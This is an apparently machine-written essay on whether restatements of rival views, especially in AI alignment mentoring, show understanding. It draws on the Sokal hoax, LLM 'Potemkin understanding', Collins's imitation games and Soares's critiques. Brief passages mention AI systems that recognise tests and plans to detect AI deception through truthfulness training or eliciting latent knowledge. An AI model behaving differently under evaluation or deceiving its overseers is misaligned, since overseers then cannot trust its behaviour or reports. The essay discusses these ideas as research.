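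An author's insincerity doesn't make an article nonsense. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a trade union economist sending a conservative magazine arguments against the minimum wage that the economist thinks are false. The magazine might print them because they are good arguments. But Sokal's hoax article contained blunders that had nothing to do with his sincerity. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel point to a passage that connects the axiom of choice with "pro-choice" politics. The axiom, a principle of set theory about picking one member from each set in a collection, has no bearing on abortion.

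The hoax has a serious weakness as evidence about the ITT, though, because the editors did not take Sokal for one of themselves. Andrew Ross, one of the editors, says they accepted the article with a good deal of hesitation, as the work of a progressive physicist unknown in their field, and that it bore little resemblance to the other articles in the issue. His co-editor Bruce Robbins, in *On Being Hoaxed*, admits that they let it pass as one physicist's opinion, "philosophically and stylistically awkward but politically convenient". Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, did not spot the hoax either. He wrote to Lingua Franca that he had taken Sokal for a physicist who knew too little of his own field's history and had been overimpressed by cultural studies. An ITT judge with that impression would have identified Sokal as an outsider.

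The editors gave these explanations after Sokal had embarrassed them, so they had an interest in making the mistake look understandable. But "politically convenient" is a weak excuse, which makes their account easier to believe. Discover's *I Refute It Thus* reports that they also said they could reasonably assume an established physicist had his physics right. Sokal answered that nobody needed physics to see how absurd his analogies between quantum mechanics and politics were.

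It is also unclear whether Sokal passed without understanding. Fuller was struck by Sokal's "vast erudition in cultural studies", though he thought it misplaced. Writing a parody requires predicting what its targets will like, and Sokal did this well.

The hoax is better evidence that readers will accept reasoning they cannot follow if it reaches a conclusion they welcome. Sokal was surprised at how readily the editors accepted his suggestion that science should serve a political agenda, and how little they noticed the article's illogic. Thirty years later, Robbins recalls in *Belittled Magazine* that the article had only four readings, all positive. The journal was not peer-reviewed, and the editors never asked a physicist. A mentor who agrees with a mentee's verdicts, or expects to see them, could be just as lenient about the reasoning behind them.

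### Correct definitions and failed applications

People can pass many exams from memory, but few would abolish exams for that reason. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a few questions are usually enough to test a person's understanding. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus with the same mistake, so an examiner can catch the error with one well-chosen question.

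Mancoridis and colleagues formally treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant item, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone is a minimal set of items that separates understanding from every human misunderstanding, so if a person's *f* agrees with *f\** on the keystone, it agrees everywhere. A language model may have misunderstandings that no human has, in which case it can get the whole keystone right and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then acknowledged that they did not rhyme.

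To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples were genuine, produce an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The material included poems from recent competitions, cases written by economics doctoral students, and forty Reddit posts, labelled by behavioural scientists, from people asking whether they were overreacting.

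| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example is genuine | 0.55 | About 28 per cent |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The figure of 0.55 is twice the error rate on the yes-or-no judgements. The researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, since a model could get half of the judgements right by chance. Even so, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether a model could use the concept. Adding some correctly judged examples to the keystone made it only a modestly better guide.

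They also ran an automated test in which a model answered a question, wrote new questions on the same concept, answered those, and then graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Such inconsistencies gave a failure rate of 0.62 on the doubled scale. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also mark its own wrong answers as correct. But they count every inconsistency as a misunderstanding, and some may have been slips by a model that could otherwise use the concept.

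A larger gap is that the study did not measure how people do on the same tasks. The researchers give examples of errors they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but these don't show how often people who can define strict dominance in game theory fail to construct a case of it. Some of the literary failures may also reflect trouble with sound more than with concepts, since language models process written text in chunks and often miscount syllables. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models, which are much more capable, may fail considerably less often.

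For restatement exercises, the study's assumption about people matters at least as much as its results on models. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a clear definition as good evidence that a human understands a concept. That is reasonable when the person has worked out the definition from their own grasp of the concept. But Carla copied her correct sentence about scalable oversight from the adherents' interpretation, so it shows very little about her own. A human mimic can therefore define a concept correctly and fail to apply it, as the models did, for the much more ordinary reason that they copied the definition.

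### When a model writes the restatement

Carla's method took an afternoon, but a language model can do the work in a minute. She can ask it for a page in the voice of a researcher at a particular company, with the usual replies to critics and no grim aphorisms. The wording will be new, so a search for copied sentences will probably find nothing. She may not even learn the vocabulary. Without a model, a mentee had to read the adherents' texts to mimic them, which sometimes led to understanding.

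In the invented figures used earlier, only one mimic in ten passed, so a pass justified 89 per cent confidence that the mentee understood the view. If models raise the mimics' pass rate to eight in ten, the same as for people who understand the view, the grader learns nothing from a pass. Nobody seems to have measured how much models raise that rate in practice.

A modified question helps less than it used to if the mentee may answer it at home. Carla can give her mentor's question about systems that recognise tests to a current model, which may well answer it properly. The answer would then show that the model can reason from the adherents' assumptions, but the mentor would learn nothing new about Carla.

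Models also make the remaining errors harder to interpret. An experienced mentor knows the usual mentee mistakes, such as treating pessimism as the whole of the MIRI view, and can take their absence as a good sign. A model may avoid all of these and make a mistake that no mentee would, where the mentor has never had to look. Carla is unlikely to catch it, since she would need to understand the view to see what was wrong. She also can't safely rely on the model to check its own work. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. The answers contradicted the original about one time in nine on average, and nearly one time in three for GPT-4o.

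## When fluency in a field's language does amount to understanding

People often understand work they have never done because they have spent a long time talking with those who do it. Criminologists can understand theft without stealing, and some sports coaches never played the sport they coach. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have built a theory of expertise on such cases, and it is the best argument against assuming that fluency involves no understanding.

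Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish two abilities that specialists usually have together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is mastery of its language, which a person can acquire by talking with specialists for long enough, without doing the work. Collins and Evans claim that someone with only the language can judge technical questions as well as specialists can. In the strongest version of this claim, which they call the strong interactional hypothesis, a person who has learned the language as fully as possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test conducted purely in words.

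Whether fluency in a field's language amounts to understanding depends on what we count as part of the language. Collins (2020) argues in *Interactional Imogen* that people usually think of fluency as explicit knowledge, but that it also brings tacit knowledge, which speakers have but can't put into words. A fluent speaker can tell which objections are serious and which results nobody in the field trusts. Nobody learns this from a glossary, so on this account anyone who really speaks the language has also gained the understanding. Collins calls this "walking the talk".

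### From beer mats to the research community

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes their five levels of specialist knowledge. The lowest, beer-mat knowledge, is enough for a pub quiz. Popular understanding comes from serious journalism and popular books, and primary source knowledge from reading research papers. Interactional expertise is the fourth level, and contributory expertise is the highest.

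Anyone with a general education, a library and some patience can reach the third level alone, but the fourth requires other people. Collins (2017), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, gives an example of what a solitary reader misses. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as the collision of two black holes. The early experimenter Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them decades before anyone else did, and in 1996 he published a paper linking his detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists across the field about the paper and found that only he had read it. They had stopped believing Weber, but an outsider could not learn that from the paper. Almost twenty years later, software that screens physics papers still accepted it.

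Carla, the mentee who collected a rival lineage's public statements in an afternoon, has some primary source knowledge. If she read everything the lineage had published, she would have much more, but she might still base her restatement on a post that adherents stopped taking seriously years ago. Forum comments help a little because they sometimes show adherents dismissing a post.

Collins and Evans suggest judging a claim to interactional expertise partly by how long a person has spent in a community's conversation, and they contrast Collins's ten intense years among physicists with the one or two years of an ordinary fieldworker. They also accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees. A mentee who has argued regularly with the lineage's members for a year would have a modest amount, and a monthly call would give much less. The mentee might also be closer to contributory expertise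 than a sociologist among physicists could be, because conceptual alignment research consists largely of argument, and finding a new flaw in an adherent's reasoning is part of that work.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, for his doctorate. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including fellow sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. He found he could talk physics with them over dinner, although he could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

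Collins tested this ability in an experiment published in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two picked him as the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had fooled the panel, but Collins insists that the test was no hoax. He was trying to give correct answers, whereas Alan Sokal had filled his hoax article with deliberate nonsense.

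Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences reproduce four of the questions. In one, a theorist proposes that a passing wave makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular, and respondents are asked whether a laser interferometer, which compares the lengths of two arms, could measure this. One respondent said yes, if the analyst added the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting one from the other. The other said it depended on the direction of the source. Neither could have reached their answer from vocabulary alone, because they had to work out what the instrument would record.

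An argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, is better evidence that he understood the physics. LIGO was building interferometers four kilometres long, and Collins sided with Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who wanted more research on noise in the project's 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could bring noise that the prototype had never shown. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought this would be a dull engineering problem and not a fundamental one.

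Collins got this worry from a previous director, who had told him that unexpected noise appeared whenever the configuration changed, but he had to see for himself that it answered the argument Barish had just made. In his notes on the transcript, he invites readers who feel they have understood his book to stop before his reply and work out what they would say. If they can't, he says, they have less interactional expertise than he does, however clear the book seemed. A mentee could take the same test with a transcript of two adherents arguing.

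### The test nine years later

By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year and thought his expertise had faded, so he took a second test to find out how much. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, and Collins answered them along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work.

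The markers scored 72 separate answers in random order, whereas in 2006 they had to guess who was who. Scores ran from 1 for "does not know" the physics to 4 for "knows" it, and the highest possible total was 32. Extra respondents, also new since 2006, showed how well people without Collins's exposure would do.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | From two social scientists familiar with the subject | From two other social scientists | From Collins |
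|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists in the field rated Collins nearly as highly as their colleagues and clearly above everyone else. The astronomers' low score is the more useful result for a mentor. The best of them had relied on seminars, papers read for review committees and popular science articles, which is roughly how a diligent mentee learns about a rival lineage. Their average answer was rated only a little better than "unconvincing". With so few respondents, the ranking may partly reflect who happened to take part, but it matches what Collins and Evans's theory predicts.

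The scores also depended on who was marking. The two social scientists who did not know the subject gave everyone about the same score. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers, and one gave scores almost at random. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and gave Collins 19, which put him level with the people who did not know the field. Collins found this puzzling and suggested that his style might have affected the score.

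Collins also made a mistake on a question about which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He thought mainly of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect was small and that tiny seismic ripples mattered far more. When he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were wrong. He says a short conversation could repair this gap in his knowledge. It was worse that he had lost track of who the physicists were. Of the 45 whose emails he saved in two days of September 2015, he roughly knew 20, so he often could not tell how seriously to take a message.

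### Why exposure predicts who passes

Collins and Evans also used imitation games to test groups of people. In these games, a judge puts questions by text to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who is pretending to. The researchers then swap the groups' roles. For example, colour-blind people pretend to see colours normally in one condition, and people with normal colour vision pretend to be colour-blind in the other. They report an identification ratio, which is the proportion of right verdicts minus the proportion of wrong ones. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right.

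| Subject | Pretenders with long exposure to the other group | Pretenders with little exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people posing as colour-sighted: 0.05 | Colour-sighted people posing as colour-blind: 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | People with it posing as people without: 0.00 | People without it posing as people with: 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind people posing as sighted: 0.13 | Sighted people posing as blind: 0.86 |

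Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that colour-blind people have been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives. People with normal vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience. Likewise, people with perfect pitch are surrounded by people without it, who may never have met anyone with it. Acting talent cannot easily explain the pattern, since the minority would have to be the better actors every time. The theory also predicts little difference where both groups have plenty of exposure, and in one set of games between men and women the ratios were 0.10 and 0.16, which is not a statistically significant difference. In games about religion, the subject nearest to a restated view, the ratio was 0.00 for pretenders with more exposure and 0.68 for those with less.

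These figures give a rough idea of how often people pass without understanding. If every judge had committed to an answer, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that pretenders fooled one judge in three, and 0.86 that they fooled one in fourteen. The second figure offers a mentor only limited reassurance, because the pretenders in these games had to answer whatever the judge thought of asking and apparently had no chance to collect stock answers beforehand, whereas Carla did.

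Rodrigo Ribeiro, who helped run the colour and pitch experiments, and his colleague Lima later argued that the games measure the judges more than the pretenders. Many people with normal vision wrongly assume that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by position. A colour-blind judge who knows about this mistake can use it to catch a pretender, but a colour-sighted judge has no equivalent trick. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that the judge's skill affects the result, but reply that the colour-blind judge learned what other people believe by talking to them, which is also interactional expertise, and that a pretender still needs to give plausible answers to pass.

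Both sides seem right, and *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) partly separates the two effects. The judges no longer asked the questions. Instead, the researchers asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group, and gave the transcripts to new judges one at a time. They still found evidence that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion. They also point out that the original analysis of the games with blind people treated every verdict as independent, although some participants had played several roles.

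### What Collins could not do

The obvious objection is that Collins could not do physics. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), he answers that people make many technical judgements without doing the work themselves. Managers choose between technologies they have never built, reviewers assess methods they have never used, and funding committees discuss calculations without performing them. Even a working physicist practises only one or two of the field's specialties and learns about the others through conversation.

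The reviewer in Physics World doubts that this makes Collins a good judge of physics. He or she would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper than a sociologist who can pass the test. The astronomers' scores suggest that such a physicist may know less about the field than the reviewer supposes, but refereeing also takes mathematics and experience with data, which neither test covered. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis and got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

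The organisers of the 2006 test asked no personal questions, such as who had supervised a respondent's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove signs of style. They also banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans defend this ban by saying that physicists do not calculate in meetings, and that many hardly need mathematics at all. But an experimenter in the field told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The ban limits what the test can show, because calculation is one way physicists find out new things. Leaving out mathematics matters less in a restatement exercise, provided that the grader asks for new conclusions, because adherents mostly reach those by argument.

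Nine judges is also a small panel. If one physicist in five could have picked Collins out, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that none of the nine did. Larger tests can be inconclusive too. *Who are you?* (2026) describes thirty games in which people impersonated a particular individual. Interrogators identified the real person 17 times, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 39 to 73 per cent. Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the test a condition of interactional expertise, and that most of their results compare groups. A critic can still question whether those group results apply to physics. A reviewer in American Scientist complains that the theory treats ordinary capacities such as colour vision as expertise. A lifetime among sighted people is also a very different education from ten years of conferences.

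Language models pose an unforeseen problem for the theory. In 2016 Collins wrote that fluent speech was still a long way off for computers, and he had long argued that they could not be intelligent because they could not take part in a society. Models have since become fluent by training largely on text. A defender of the theory could call that training a kind of immersion, but would then have to give up the idea that fluency takes years of conversation with specialists.

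Collins and Evans argue persuasively that long exposure can produce real understanding and that people who have it tend to pass, but this does not show that everyone who passes has it. When Collins met a new question, he had to work out what followed from his picture of the instruments, as the last abilities on Hills's list require. A mimic who happened to have his seven answers in their notes would have received the same verdicts from the nine judges without working anything out. On the question about underground detectors, a mimic could even have done better than Collins by copying a sentence from a 2011 review article.

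## How restatements turn into polite summaries

A restatement can fail by being too agreeable. A polite summary is fair in tone but leaves out what makes a view distinctive, or what other people find objectionable about it. Its writer often roughly understands the reasoning, while a jargon mimic keeps the view's sharpest phrases without understanding the reasoning behind them.

### Two poor restatements of one claim

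Soares claims that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI pursue any chosen goal. He gives the example of an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its builders could train it to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects it to pursue something else after the sharp left turn. He chose diamond because it is an easy goal. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, which is much simpler to define than truth, and the AI would not have to accept correction from its operators. He also says that most of the field is not working on this problem.

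Suppose two mentees restate the claim. Dana writes that giving advanced AI systems reliable goals remains an important challenge, and that current methods may need further work before people can depend on them. Ben, who earlier applied the term "sharp left turn" to the wrong event, writes that a diamond maximizer's alignment will not survive the turn, because there is an attractor for capabilities and none for alignment.

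Almost any alignment researcher could agree with Dana's sentence, including the ones Soares thinks are working on the wrong problem. She has turned "no idea how" into "further work" and dropped Soares's complaint about his colleagues. Ben's sentence sounds much more like Soares. But if the mentor asks why Soares talks about diamonds when nobody wants a universe full of them, Ben may answer that diamonds stand for the strange goals an AI might pick up. That is backwards, because making diamonds is the goal the builders chose and failed to instil.

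Dana might answer the same question well. People soften a view for many reasons besides ignorance, and she may not want to insult researchers her mentor knows. A polite summary is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than Ben's answer about diamonds, though it isn't evidence of understanding either.

The rude part of a view is often one of the premises supporting it. Dana left out Soares's complaint that the central problem is neglected, and that neglect is his main reason for pessimism.

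### Why imitations come out mild

The behavioural scientist Michael Yeomans tested how well people describe their opponents' arguments in *The straw man effect* (2022). His participants were partisans on both sides of the debate over ObamaCare, the 2010 American health insurance law. They played an imitation game in which they described the most common arguments for and against the law, and they had an incentive to do well. Yeomans then used language-processing software to measure where the imitations differed from the genuine arguments.

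The partisans showed a limited ability to simulate the other side and to tell genuine arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, which is surprising because most people think of a straw man as a caricature. A supporter of the law who has to speak for its opponents may choose the objection that seems most reasonable, such as the cost, and never mention that some opponents regard the law as an assault on their freedom. The result misrepresents the opponents, even though they might not object to anything in it.

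Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated participants gave better accounts of their own side but not of the other. This suggests that reading widely about a dispute can give a mentee a richer version of their own lineage's position while leaving their version of the rival's as thin as before, even though a mentor might expect a well-read mentee to restate the rival view well. However, Yeomans studied partisans' arguments about one law, and imitations of the other side are not always mild. In a study of Democrats and Republicans, they sounded as partisan as genuine statements.

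Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, gives a more detailed account of how an imitation becomes mild. In 2011 he took up Caplan's challenge and wrote a blog post defending liberal positions as a liberal would. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, and he discussed the reasons in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*.

Somin left out the hostility of many liberals, who say that advocates of free markets are apologists for corporate interests, or that the rich use the market to exploit the poor. He wrote instead in the restrained style he uses to defend his own views. His reason was respectable, since aggressive rhetoric puts off readers who don't already agree. But he concedes that readers see a willingness to attack opponents as a mark of the true believer, and that people with strong convictions may see such attacks as "reflections of a deeper truth". The charge that the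 market is a tool of exploitation is both an insult and a theory of how markets work, so a writer who leaves it out to be polite also leaves out the theory.

He also spent a significant part of the post answering standard objections in advance. He does this in his libertarian writing too, and he wanted to show that he knew how liberals answer their critics. A mentee who wants to look thorough will be tempted to do the same. But the first objections that come to mind are usually those of the mentee's own side, so the restatement starts to reflect the concerns of the rival's critics instead of the rival's own. An adherent writing for other adherents might not mention those objections at all.

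He also steelmanned the left through his choice of topics. He wrote about market failure, poverty and discrimination, partly because they are central to liberal thought and partly because he considers the left's case relatively strong there. He chose absolute poverty over income inequality for the same reason. If Carla chose topics this way when restating the views of the lineage that trains and tests present-day models, she might dwell on its laboratory results, which her own mentor respects, and say little about its confidence that researchers can correct their mistakes in time. Each sentence could be accurate, but the page as a whole would describe a view she already half holds.

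Commenters noticed that Somin had simulated the kind of liberal most like himself, one with a utilitarian streak who respects mainstream economics. Somin admits that a left-wing communitarian with a low opinion of economics would have been harder to imitate. He replies that his imaginary liberal would still let the state spend half or more of national income, while he would prefer a state about a fifth of that size. That is a fair point, but a writer who picks the nearest opponent can keep most of their own assumptions and change only the conclusion, which takes much less understanding than reasoning from unfamiliar assumptions.

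Somin points out that anyone imitating a libertarian has to make the same choice. Some libertarians argue from natural rights and others from good consequences, and whichever kind the writer imitates, the others can say he got them wrong. So part of Somin's failure may have come from the breadth of the word "liberal". His readers also knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, which made them wary and meant that this was not a proper ITT. Nobody can tell from one post how much each factor contributed, and a sceptical audience might have rejected a genuine liberal who wrote as mildly as he did.

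### What agreement measures

Fourteen years later, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a much larger test. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, they turned Caplan's idea into a measure of open-mindedness that does not rely on asking people to rate themselves, since hardly anyone will admit to being closed-minded.

Six hundred British writers took part, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccination and Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on each side and, for each, gave three reasons that person might offer, which produced 1,200 arguments per dispute. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each dispute, then each rated 60 arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Every argument received ratings from ten people on each side, who did not know which side its author was on.

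Brand and colleagues asked people who held a view to rate how much they agreed with imitations of it, not to guess who was genuine. An imitation passed the absolute criterion if its rating was at least 6 ("agree"). To pass the relative criterion, it had to match the average rating that adherents gave to genuine arguments for their own view, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| View imitated | Adherents' average rating of genuine arguments | Adherents' average rating of imitations | Pass mark on the relative criterion | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
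|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 6 | 71% | 71% |
| Not being vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 | 6 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 | 6 | 54% | 49% |
| For leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 5 | 66% | 44% |
| For remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 5 | 64% | 46% |

The pass marks in the table follow from the averages. For arguments against vaccination, both criteria require a 6 and should give the same pass rate, so one of the published figures may be slightly off. The rates are for arguments rather than people, so a writer could pass on one argument and fail on the next.

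Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of a dispute was better at passing the relative criterion, and they conclude that mutual understanding is high even in polarized debates. They also say the figures could be interpreted as either surprising success or surprising failure. The averages support their optimistic conclusion, because imitations scored only slightly below genuine arguments in the disputes over Brexit and veganism. The gap was wider for vaccination, at about three-quarters of a point for arguments in favour of it.

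Veganism shows what can go wrong with this way of scoring. Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of 4.49, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation of a non-vegan could therefore pass even if non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Vegans passed by this relative criterion 71 per cent of the time, exactly as often as non-vegans did when imitating vegans, but non-vegans agreed with only 32 per cent of vegans' imitations. Brand and colleagues prefer the relative figure because non-vegans are lukewarm about all such arguments, and it would be unfair to blame vegans for that. They are right that the low absolute rate doesn't show that vegans are ignorant, but the high relative rate doesn't show that they are well informed. Non-vegans gave arguments for veganism an average of 4.55, slightly more than they gave their own side's, so a typical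 argument for being vegan would have passed the relative criterion as an argument against it.

Agreement ratings can also favor bland restatements when adherents feel strongly. Suppose ten adherents of the MIRI lineage rate two restatements of their view. The first is that AI could become very dangerous if people develop it carelessly, and all ten rate it 6. The second is that the first AI able to outthink humanity will almost certainly kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it a goal. Six adherents rate this 7, and four, who would put the odds or the reason differently, rate it 3. On the absolute criterion, the first statement passes with all ten raters and the second with six, although the second is far closer to what separates the lineage from its rivals, most of whom would also agree with the first.

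Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for the reasons people on the other side would give, rather than the best or most coherent ones, because they think open-mindedness means knowing the range of reasons people actually have. Knowing the most common reasons is worthwhile, and it may be enough for a conversation between neighbours. But a mentor usually wants to know whether the mentee can reason from the rival's assumptions, and three short reasons leave little room to show that.

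The researchers also edited the arguments before anyone rated them. They put everything into the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles", and removed the sarcasm and abuse that many writers had added. One had written of vaccine refusers, "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic", but raters saw only a first-person statement that the speaker expected to become magnetic. The edits were reasonable, since raters would otherwise have spotted the impostors immediately and might have marked arguments down for the insults. But as a result, the pass rates describe restatements that the researchers had made polite. Anonymous writers in an online survey often felt no need to soften a rival's view, which suggests that people who do so in front of a mentor may be doing it because someone they respect is reading.

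Brand and colleagues predicted that people who spent more time researching a topic, or discussing it with people who disagreed, would pass more often. They found no evidence of this, and the only relationships they found were in the opposite direction. People who often discussed vaccination with opponents were slightly less likely to pass. On the absolute criterion, the same was true of people who often researched veganism or discussed it with opponents. The veganism result may only reflect that vegans read and talk about veganism more than other people do, and that they were writing for a lukewarm audience.

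This fits Yeomans's finding about political sophistication, but it seems to conflict with Collins and Evans, who found that long exposure to a group predicts who can pass as a member of it. One explanation is that the writers' exposure was shallow. Brand and colleagues counted anyone who discussed the topic in most months as a frequent discusser, which is much less exposure than ten years of attending physics conferences, and people in an argument may spend much of it preparing their next reply. The task was also easy without any exposure, because nearly everyone in Britain has heard three reasons for eating meat. A mentor therefore can't assume that a mentee who debates the rival lineage every month has learned how its adherents think.

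People who passed had kinder opinions of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the criterion. In the veganism dispute, 44 per cent of those who failed on the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents are immoral, compared with 70 per cent of those who passed. On the relative criterion, the figures were 56 and 58 per cent. The larger difference probably arose because the absolute criterion mostly passed non-vegans and failed vegans, who are more likely to have a moral objection to the other side. For Brexit, 38 per cent of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents are ignorant, compared with 41 per cent of those who passed. These effects are small, and would be hard to interpret even if they were larger, because people may think well of their opponents as a result of understanding them, or may write generous restatements because they already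 think well of them.

### Repairing an argument with one's own assumptions

Steelmanning can produce a more flattering kind of polite summary. The writer finds a weak point in the rival's argument and strengthens it with one of their own beliefs. The conclusion stays the same, but the thinking that leads to it is now the writer's.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on straw men, gives an example in which Philo says that the American Philosophical Association should amend its Eastern hiring process because the process is expensive, inconvenient and stressful for everyone. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable. Her reply is a straw man, since Philo only asked for changes. Suppose we add a third philosopher, Theo, who wants to be more generous. He thinks complaints about stress are feeble, so he says Philo's real point is that short interviews are a poor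 way to predict who will teach and write well.

Theo's argument may well be better than Philo's, but it leads to different conclusions about new cases. If the association made the interviews free, convenient and relaxed, Philo would have little left to complain about, while someone who held Theo's version would object as much as before. Philo might not notice the substitution. She could easily thank Theo and adopt his argument, and he would then have satisfied Rapoport's rule without describing what she thought when she spoke.

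In alignment research, a writer can make the same substitution by assuming that everyone is trying to solve the problem the writer considers central. In 2022 Soares published short restatements of other researchers' plans, written as speeches by imaginary versions of those researchers, and explained after each one why he thought the plan missed the hard part of alignment. He was not steelmanning. He called one speaker "possibly-mischaracterized" and apologised for not having first consulted the researchers in more depth. Several of them, or their collaborators, replied, which makes this an unusually well-documented test of whether a leading expert can restate his colleagues' views.

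In one speech, an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed training AI systems to be truthful so that people could ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone. Soares answered that keeping a capable system truthful is at least as hard as keeping it fixed on diamonds, so the plan assumed a solution to the central problem. The idea came up in a paper on truthful AI, whose alignment appendix had predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties. Its main author replied to Soares that they had never thought truthfulness would get round the central problem. The paper was also partly about how society might govern AI, but Soares left this out when he restated the idea as a plan for alignment.

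Soares treated eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in much the same way. ELK is a research project, associated with Christiano, that aims to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Soares described it as a second system that would report the moment the first began to contemplate deception. A researcher on the project answered that its researchers explicitly do not rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. They want reliable answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge whether an action's consequences are good, and are comfortable not understanding much of what the AI is thinking. The researcher also said that ELK was not intended to solve the sharp left turn.

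These corrections partly supported Soares's argument that most of the field was not working on the sharp left turn. One researcher agreed that ELK wasn't, and Shah accepted that the plans he considers don't engage much with that scenario, explaining that he thinks it unlikely. So Soares was largely right about what his colleagues were not doing, but his restatements gave readers little idea why. A researcher who doubts that the sharp left turn will happen can sensibly choose a plan that ignores it, but Soares's version makes that choice look like an oversight because it leaves out the doubt.

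Some of Soares's errors made a view more extreme instead of milder. His imaginary Richard Ngo said that he didn't see why Soares was worried. The real Ngo replied that he was worried for the same reasons and gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right, but he didn't see why Soares was so confident. In a more mundane error, Soares presented a descriptive account of human values as Wentworth's main project. Wentworth said it was something that had once come up in a conversation with Yudkowsky.

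Wentworth then made a similar mistake himself. Christiano had written that he prefers to identify the hardest concrete difficulties he can understand and work on those, without assuming he already knows the hard part of alignment. Wentworth summarized this, uncharitably by his own account, as simply assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he did not mean "formalized". He meant that he could discuss examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and revise his picture if the difficulty turned up somewhere else.

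Another commenter thought critics should quote what people have published and avoid imaginary paraphrases. On this view a critic doesn't need to pass an ITT, because readers can check the quotations. Quoting would have helped with the paper on truthfulness, whose appendix already contained the correction. It would have helped Wentworth less, since he could have quoted the word "concrete" accurately and still given it his own meaning.

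## Why graders accept fluent restatements

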